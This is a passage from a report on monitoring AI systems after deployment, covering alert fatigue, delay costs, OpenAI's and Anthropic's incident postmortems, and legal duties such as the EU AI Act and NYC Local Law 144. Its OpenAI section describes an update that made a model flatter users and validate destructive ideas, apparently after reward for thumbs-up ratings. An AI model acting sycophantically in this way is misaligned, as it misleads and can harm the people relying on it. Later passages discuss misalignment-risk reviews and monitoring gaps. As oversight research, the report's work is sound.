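The sources describe only a few kinds of response, mainly guardrails for generative systems and retraining for older kinds of model. Most are automatic, and both of these usually take an action that engineers chose in advance, whatever caused the problem. A lender with automatic retraining could therefore respond quickly to the income fault but take the wrong action.

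Agents add to the manual work. In Dynatrace's survey of leaders of agent projects, 44% said their organisations still used manual methods to review messages between agents, and 42% said they had limited ability to trace and troubleshoot agents' actions in real time. Vendors advertise faster repairs. The monitoring company Sentry reports that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues list this among the claims made without a formal evaluation.

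The reviewers propose giving each request an identifier that follows it through every layer of the system, so that software can rank the likely locations of a fault. Researchers could test this software by deliberately corrupting data or breaking a component and measuring how often it identifies the right location. For responses, the reviewers suggest starting with recommendations to staff, moving to actions that a person approves, and automating an action only after it has proved correct. The lender could begin with a rule that recommends human review for any subgroup whose approvals fall sharply.

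### What makes alerts hard to act on

Naveed and colleagues also counted how many of their 94 sources mention each difficulty and how many offer a method that addresses at least part of it.

| Difficulty | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the cause across a system's components | 31 | Only a few |
| Organisational and skill gaps | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between aims such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
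| Alert quality and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

Drift detection has attracted more solutions than complaints, but the reverse is true of finding causes and assigning responsibility. These counts are a rough guide to which problems matter most, because a source that mentions a problem in passing counts as much as one that studied it. Only about a third of the mentions come from interviews, surveys and other studies of practitioners. Most of the rest come from papers and websites that present a tool, where there is an incentive to mention the problems the tool solves.

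Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to ignore alerts after too many false or trivial ones. If a bank's 50 drift tests raise 2.5 false alarms a day and each takes three hours to investigate, the work would occupy one analyst full-time. One real fault can also set off many alerts. A wrong income field could trigger a data-quality rule, a drift test on incomes, another on the model's scores and a fairness alert, each going to a different team. Naveed and colleagues list merging such duplicates as an unsolved problem, and conclude that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigation without improving the response.

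A team can reduce the problem by recording what happened after each alert. If nobody has acted on any of a monitor's last 30 alerts, the team should change the monitor's threshold or switch it off. The team should also inspect some cases that raised no alert, because a threshold adjusted only to avoid false alarms will eventually miss real faults.

Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops often raised more basic problems. Rao and colleagues quote their comments from notes, nearly word for word. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a correction or a review, and some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

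Participants also said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, particularly for long agent tasks or when a person has to review results, and that some organisations may avoid it for that reason. They said suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and developers are under pressure to release products quickly. They also described a shortage of qualified staff, and said an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Rao and colleagues do not report how many people held each view, so the remarks show the range of problems but not how common each one is.

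Ownership is hard to assign at the lender because the income fault involves several departments. Data engineers manage the supplier's files, data scientists look after the model, credit risk sets the cut-off, and compliance worries about discrimination. Each could truthfully say its own part was working. So besides naming an owner for the monitor, the lender needs to decide who leads an investigation that involves several departments, who may change a threshold and who may approve a response.

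### What delay costs

The number of people a fault harms depends on the total delay:

harm = people affected per month × (months to detect + months to diagnose + months to repair)

The lender's fault reduces group B's approvals by 12 a month. At a lender ten times as large, with 10,000 applications a month, it would reduce them by 120.

| Time until the fault is found and fixed | Approvals lost, 1,000 applications a month | Approvals lost, 10,000 applications a month |
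|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | 120 |
| One quarter | 36 | 360 |
| One quarter plus ten working days | 42 | 420 |
| One year | 144 | 1,440 |

If the 1,440 people who were refused loans would have repaid as often as group B's approved borrowers did in the launch test, almost 1,200 of them were creditworthy.

The bottom row applies to a lender that relies on an annual audit and whose fault begins just after one. A fault that starts at a random point in the year would go undetected for six months on average, which would mean 720 lost approvals at the larger lender. That lender has enough applicants to check its ratio every month. With 2,000 applications from group B, a monthly check with a threshold of 0.80 would catch a fall to 0.75 about 99% of the time and would raise a false alarm in fewer than one month in 100. The smaller lender cannot catch the fall as reliably without many more false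 alarms, so it has more to gain from monitoring the income data directly.

Faster detection helps less if the later steps are slow. If the larger lender detects the fault within a day but its departments take three months to agree on the cause, it will still lose about 360 approvals. A temporary measure, such as human review of part-time applicants, can stop the harm before the lender has diagnosed the fault, so the authority to restrict the model is as useful as a better detector.

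### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened before and after the release.

Before launch, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process included no test for it. Managers had to weigh the good results against the unease of a few testers, and they released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

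The cause was probably a combination of training changes that had each looked useful on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured success by thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. Participants in the NIST workshops identified this general problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

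OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

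The whole episode lasted about five days, which is quick for a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company could act without a full diagnosis because the trouble had started with one recent release, the old version still existed, and someone had the authority to restore it. The lender cannot fix its income fault by restoring an earlier version, because nobody there had released anything.

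Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics are good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, give more weight to expert testers and announce even small updates. The new grounds for blocking a release matter most, because the decision-makers had heard the testers' concern and launched anyway.

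### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic took much longer to repair faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. Its engineers had to find the causes before they knew what to undo. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the drop in quality to three separate errors in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
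|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 August | Software that picks the next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

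The routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud, and it had not yet reached Amazon's cloud when Anthropic published its account.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual mix of praise and complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

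The routing fault's small initial size also helps to explain the delay. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If it had lowered the share of good answers to those requests from 90% to 70%, the model's overall share would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points, which few tests could detect. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

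Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different equipment, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and then fail. A temporary fix from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until engineers removed that fix in August. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples.

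The company reversed the change behind the corrupted output and added a test for unexpected characters. It replaced the word-selection method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### A similar case in 2026

Another Anthropic account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026 and describes three changes that had made the company's programming products seem less capable.

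| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What tests showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in the evaluations used |

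Anthropic changed the default deliberately. Its tests had correctly measured the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It reversed the change after users said they would rather have better answers by default.

The deletion of old reasoning was a programming error. The software was supposed to clear it once, after an hour without activity, but did so at every later step, so the agent kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated experiments hid the error in most of the versions that staff used, and finding the cause took more than a week. Broader evaluations, run with individual lines of the instructions removed, eventually linked the shorter replies to a 3% drop in performance.

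As in 2025, internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and users' reports led to the repairs. The earlier improvements may still have worked, because these faults were in Claude Code and related products, and the service that supplies the model to other companies was unaffected. The faults show why monitoring the model alone is not enough. Anthropic responded by having more employees use the public version and by testing every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model. Changes that might reduce quality would go out gradually, after a longer trial.

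During the investigation, Anthropic also ran a small test of automated diagnosis by giving its code-review tool the faulty changes to inspect. The tool found the deletion error when it used the newer model, Opus 4.7, and had enough surrounding code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. The result suggests that software could take over more of this work, although checking a change already under suspicion is easier than finding the right one among hundreds.

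Companies choose which incidents to describe in public, and they would rarely publish a long article about a fault that a monitor caught within an hour. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often users notice problems before monitors do. A lender should still be wary of relying on complaints. Programmers who use the same tool every day can compare its answers and discuss them online, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't know that 11 others were refused that month for the same reason.

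### Keeping the monitoring going

Monitors need maintenance because the system around them changes. A new model may need new reference data, and a new loan product may make an old threshold meaningless. Naveed and colleagues recommend periodic reviews and list testing monitors and safely retiring old ones among the open problems. The lender could test its monitor twice a year by feeding it copies of old records with altered incomes, then checking that the right person receives the alert and knows what to do.

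The budget has to cover this work as well as the software. An analyst who is fully busy building new models will not have time to investigate an alert. The underwriters who would replace the model also need regular practice, or the head of credit risk will hesitate to call on them. Since good monitoring produces few visible events, its budget is easy to cut. A record of faults found, and of approvals saved by finding them early, would help the head of credit risk defend it.

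The power to stop a system depends partly on who controls it. The lender can switch off its own loan model, but it can't restore an earlier version of a supplier's language model once the supplier has withdrawn that version. During Anthropic's 2025 faults, a business customer could report the problem, change to another model or stop using the service. The lender should therefore have a backup for its borrowers' assistant, even if it is only a staffed telephone line. Developers of models that anyone can download have even less control. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called such models "impossible to retract".

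Monitoring products can also disappear or change owners. WhyLabs sold software that monitored AI systems for drift, security problems and declining performance. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition* reports that the company announced it was shutting down, after a deal that gave Apple the right to hire some WhyLabs employees and a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. European Commission records date the deal to 24 January 2025. WhyLabs has made its platform open source, and Naveed and colleagues list it among the open-source tools on their map.

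Arize, Langfuse, Galileo and NannyML all have new owners, and Amazon has closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers. A sale can bring a product more money and engineers. CRN reports a price of $915 million for Arize, which suggests that the buyer, Dynatrace, wanted the product as well as its staff. Dynatrace said when it announced the purchase that nothing would change immediately for customers, but a lender with five-year loans may need the monitor for longer than Dynatrace's current plans last.

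Open-source code offers some protection, since users can keep running it after the company has gone. They will still need somebody to fix security flaws and adapt it to new versions of other software. The lender can also protect itself by keeping its decision logs, reference data, thresholds and alert history in its own storage, in a format that other programs can read. It can calculate its quarterly ratio from just the counts of applications and approvals for each group, so an engineer could rebuild that monitor in a day or two. Rebuilding a system that traces an agent's every step would take much longer.

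## Legal duties and independent checks after launch

The lender chose its own metric, interval and threshold, and its head of credit risk could change any of them at any time. In some fields, the law limits these choices. For any such rule, it helps to know who must measure the system, how often and against what threshold, who sees the result, and what must happen if the result is bad. Most rules are clear about who measures, but few set a threshold.

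### The EU AI Act

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for judging whether people are creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own loan model is both the provider and the deployer.

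*Article 72* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. The article sets no monitoring interval or numerical threshold, so a provider that wants either has to put it in its own monitoring plan. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see but the public can't. Under a separate article, a provider that finds its system in breach of the requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

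The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for monitoring and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use. This is close to operational oversight, because a bad finding leads to a specific action. But someone still has to decide what counts as a reason, and a head of credit risk could argue either way about a ratio of 0.75.

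Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a slow fault. If an analyst started work at the end of the lender's twelfth month, and the lender had kept only the minimum, the analyst would have logs from months seven to twelve. These were all recorded after the supplier changed its income code, so the analyst would have no logs from before the change to compare them with.

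The AI Act makes special provision for lenders whose internal governance is already regulated by EU financial-services law. Complying with that law counts as meeting the deployer's monitoring duty, and the lender can build the provider's duties into its existing procedures. The Act may therefore change a large bank's paperwork more than its monitoring.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if no one is injured. The final guidance had still not appeared as of summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

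### Later dates and a voluntary template

Lenders and employers were due to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

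The delay covers Article 26 but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter and so appears to have applied since August 2026. Article 72 has little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system, and the requirements that a provider is supposed to check, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. The high-risk duties apply to a system put into service before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that launched its model in November 2027 could run it unchanged for years without these duties. The supplier's new income code would presumably not count as a design change, so the fault that kept group B from getting loans would not bring the model under the Act.

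The amendment also weakened the rules for the monitoring plan. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* prints the old and new wording together. The Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template listing the plan's required elements. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before lenders have to comply. The legislators wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisations. A provider that waits for the template will have very little time to choose metrics, find the data and train someone to respond to alerts.

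One change in the amendment makes fairness monitoring easier. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data for bias checks. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, so a lender that buys its model can now use such data for its own checks. The new article explicitly does not require these companies to look for bias.

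Enforcement depends on national authorities, and several countries had not appointed theirs by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A deployer that suspends a system in one of those countries might have nobody to notify.

### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, and then monitor it through testing and periodic human review. The monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting in which staff use it.

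The previous administration's memorandum required a human review at least once a year. M-25-21 requires periodic human review but lets each agency set the interval and any threshold. Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place, and are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations.

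Agencies report on their AI mainly through public inventories, which they update every year. These list each system's purpose and whether the agency considers it high-impact. An inventory is a record, like a model card, and it can show that a benefits agency uses a model to detect fraud without showing how often the model has been wrong since launch. So although the memorandum requires monitoring, it gives outsiders few ways to check the measurements.

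### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and more specific. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion has needed an independent bias audit every year, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio, which the law calls an impact ratio, by sex, race and ethnicity. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

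The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

In an early check of compliance, 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Many of the other employers may have been acting legally, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Many employers also lack race and gender data for applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University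 Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, so they could not easily supply what an auditor needs.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report finding 116 audits, published in 44 reports, by early November 2024. They describe extensive difficulty locating them, a poor result for a law meant to inform job applicants.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits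 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published nothing, which are probably less compliant.

The city relied mostly on complaints, but when state auditors called its hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department also did not routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year, so an employer that published an audit in 2023 and none afterward would probably not hear from the department.

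The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that its limited resources justified waiting for complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and rarely searches for violations would have little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and monitoring of the annual audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why complaints were so rare.

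That may change under new leadership. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and Sam Levine, its commissioner for ten months, has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### What an annual selection-rate audit can miss

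Local Law 144 does not cover loans, but the lender's figures show how the law's audit method can miss a recent fault. Suppose an auditor pools all the decisions from the model's first year. Group A's approval rate was 60% throughout, while group B's was 51% for the first six months and 45% for the last six, an average of 48%. The ratio for the year is 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80, which is not below the lender's threshold, even though the ratio has been 0.75 for six months and group B has lost 72 approvals. If the fault had begun a month later, the annual ratio would have been about 0.81.

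Pooling data across employers can hide a problem in the same way. The city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. Suppose ten employers of equal size use it, and each selects half of its male applicants. Nine select 45% of women and one selects 30%. The combined ratio is 0.87, but at the tenth employer it is 0.60. A woman who read the summary on that employer's website would get a false impression of her chances.

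The audit also covers only some groups and one kind of outcome. The required categories do not include age or disability, and the auditor may leave out a racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As in lending, the ratio does not show whether the tool rejects good candidates more often in one group than another. It also does not count people who never apply. If a new advertising campaign halved the number of women who applied but the tool selected the same share of them, half as many women would be selected and the ratio would stay the same.

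The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and its metrics. They work for an auditing company and found the problems while writing software to automate the audits, so they have a commercial interest as well as practical experience.

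The annual ratio is still useful. It is easy to calculate, any two auditors with the same data should get the same number, and a very low figure deserves an explanation. It would be more useful if the auditor reported each quarter separately, which requires no extra data.

### Medical devices

US medical device makers had legal duties after launch long before they used machine learning. Under the medical device reporting rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It has five working days to report if it has to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have to report deaths within ten working days. The FDA puts many of these reports in a public database.

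This rule has a clear trigger and a deadline, but it applies only after someone has noticed an event and connected it with the device. It suits a prediction model less well than a pump that stops, because doctors may never learn that a patient's risk score was too low. No single case would have revealed the fairness drift that Davis and colleagues measured in veterans' hospitals.

The FDA has a more suitable instrument for planned updates, the predetermined change control plan, described in guidance it finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test each one and what performance the new version must reach. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided each new version reaches the agreed performance. The manufacturer therefore sets the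 performance targets, but the FDA reviews them before any update is released under the plan. The plan is optional, however, and doesn't cover changes in the patients.

The next table applies the opening questions to each rule.

| Rule | Who measures | How often | Threshold | Who sees the result | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | Provider's choice | Provider; regulators on request | Correction or withdrawal if the system breaches the Act |
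| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | As the provider instructs | "Reason to consider" that there is a risk | Provider and authority, if there is a risk | Suspension |
| M-25-21 | Federal agency | Periodically | Agency's choice | Mainly the agency | End of use if minimum practices are missing |
| Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | Yearly | None | Public, in summary | Nothing beyond publication |
| FDA reporting rule | Manufacturer and hospitals | After an event | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | FDA; often the public | Report within a deadline |

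Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws that requires an outside party to do the measuring. It is also the only one that does not require any action when the result is bad.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The largest AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine them from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

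OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users and developers, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside models. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

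| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent |
| Company's rights | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Broad access matters because an evaluator with a fixed scope can miss a problem just outside it. Several evaluators with different methods may also find more problems than a single organisation can, so neither arrangement is clearly better.

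METR showed what inside information can add when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

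The review also covered monitoring. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A single review of one company can't show how common such gaps are, but it is a good reason to treat a developer's own description of its monitoring as incomplete.

METR's reasoning also implies that the conclusion could become outdated. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment, however well the previous one went. An annual audit would be too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year.

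Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its conduct. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, get their access and publication rights through agreements with the companies, and these rights don't include the power to stop a system. If evaluators tell the public that monitoring is weak, the company still decides what to do. They may also hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation they need for their next report, although METR's review suggests that they can withstand this pressure.

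### Should the law fix the interval and the threshold?

The best argument for fixed requirements is that people can check whether they have been met. State auditors could find at least 17 potential violations in New York because the law specifies what an employer has to calculate and post. They would have struggled to show that an employer's monitoring was not "proportionate". Fixed rules also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by not looking for problems, and they let a compliance officer cite a legal requirement to the sales department rather than a personal opinion. A fixed interval between checks limits how long a fault can go unnoticed.

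The main argument against setting monitoring intervals and thresholds by law is that the right numbers depend on the system. Suppose a regulator ordered every lender to check its selection-rate ratio monthly and investigate anything below 0.80. A lender with 10,000 applications a month would hardly ever get a false alarm, while one with 1,000 and an equally fair model would get one about one month in five. The smaller lender would pay for most of the useless investigations, and might reasonably decide to drop the model and return to human underwriters, whose decisions no one measures. A regulator could set different intervals for lenders of different sizes, but it would then have to do the same for hospitals, employers and chatbots.

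Fixed numbers are even harder to justify for the most advanced systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models, and that rapid technical change has left little stable scientific consensus. A law that prescribed today's tests could require companies to keep running them after better ones appeared. Goodhart's law also applies, since an employer could improve its published ratio just by selecting fewer people from the favoured group.

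These objections apply more to numbers in legislation than to other fixed duties. A law could require every company to write down its metric, interval, threshold, responsible person and planned response before launch, keep a log of alerts, and show the plan and the log to a regulator. The lender's entry would take half a page. An inspector who knew no statistics could ask for the last four quarterly ratios and find out what the head of credit risk did about the ratio of 0.75. The FDA's change control plans already work somewhat like this for updates, and the EU's abandoned binding template could have done the same for monitoring.

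The weakness of this approach is that a company may choose a threshold so lenient that it never triggers an alert. The regulator needs staff who can recognise this and object. New York's department could have consulted the city's technology office about the audits it reviewed, but seldom did.

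## Whether the tools change outcomes

An inspector could confirm that the lender has a written monitoring plan, four quarterly ratios and a log of every alert, and still not know whether the monitor has made group B's applicants any better off.

People who build or recommend responsible-AI tools make four different claims about them, and often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | At the lender |
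|---|---|---|
| People can use the tool | Observation of practitioners doing tasks with it | An analyst can set up the monitor and read the result |
| People do use it | Surveys, usage logs or public code | The monitor ran in each of the last four quarters |
| It changes what developers do | A comparison of similar teams with and without it | Staff fixed the income fault sooner |
| It changes what happens to people | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | The model refused fewer creditworthy applicants |

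*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) classes the first claim as usability and the last two as effectiveness, which requires a causal link between the tool and a desired result in a particular setting. A datasheet, for example, is supposed to make data misuse less likely. To test that, researchers would need a way to measure misuse, which may not exist, and comparable teams that worked without datasheets.

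The last claim is hard to prove even at one lender. If staff find and fix the income fault one quarter and ten working days after it starts, group B loses 42 approvals. If the fault would otherwise have lasted a year, group B would have lost 144, so the monitor prevented about 102 of those losses. But if a loan officer would have noticed the odd incomes just as soon, the monitor prevented none. The lender can't tell from its records which would have happened.

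A trial across lenders could test whether the monitor changes outcomes, but it would have to be large. Suppose 100 lenders take part, half of them chosen at random to use the monitor, and a fault like this one begins at each lender in an average of one quarter out of 20. In a year, about nine lenders in each half would have a fault, so the researchers would be comparing only about 18 lenders in total. They would also need a way to find faults in the half without monitors.

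### What four reviews found

Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications that describe evaluations of 27 responsible-AI tools. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative and done in a laboratory setting, and most tested whether people could use the tool. Few examined whether it changed AI development in the way its designers wanted. The review covers only public documents, so it would miss a company's internal trial. Berman and colleagues chose this limit because a buyer can't consult unpublished evaluations either.

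Part of the explanation is that researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that produces many of these tools, have long treated a usability study as a condition of publication, even when it is poorly suited to the tool's purpose. Usability studies are also cheap and worth doing, since nobody benefits from a tool that people can't operate. But two earlier critics in the same field pointed out that a tool can be easy to use and still not be useful.

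In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) classified 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They collected the tools between August 2022 and September 2023. Many of the tools help auditors evaluate a system or manage standards, but far fewer help them discover harms, communicate results or press for changes. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own.

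These gaps matter because an audit changes a system only if somebody acts on it. Some early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores led to changes under pressure from journalists, academics and campaigners, so crediting the measuring software with the whole effect would be misleading. Ojewale and colleagues searched mainly in English and found their interviewees largely through their own professional networks, so their findings mostly cover North America and Europe.

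The largest review of practice, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, covers 161 studies published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, while three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence that awareness and use have grown. One interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. The studies are much weaker evidence about behaviour, because people who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI may make their habits sound better than they are.

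The count also depends on the review's selection rules, which admitted only studies involving industry practitioners. A study that measured loan refusals before and after a bank adopted a tool, without interviewing anyone at the bank, would not have qualified. More experiments may therefore exist than the two among the review's 161 studies. Even so, the research that companies and regulators draw on for advice consists overwhelmingly of practitioners' own accounts.

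Naveed and colleagues provide the best count for monitoring, broken down here for the 78 sources that present a method or tool.

| Kind of evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| None, only claims about production use | 45 |
| Public dataset | 11 |
| Proprietary dataset | 11 |
| User study | 2 |
| Live production system | 9 |

Tool websites and other non-academic sources account for 42 of the 45 without an evaluation. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise reports monitoring over ten billion predictions. Both figures support the second claim, that people use the product, but a buyer could easily take them as support for the fourth. Eight of the nine live evaluations appeared in academic publications. Across all the evaluations, researchers mostly measured detection accuracy, speed and data quality, and rarely measured effects on the monitors' users or on the business.

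### Experiments and live evaluations

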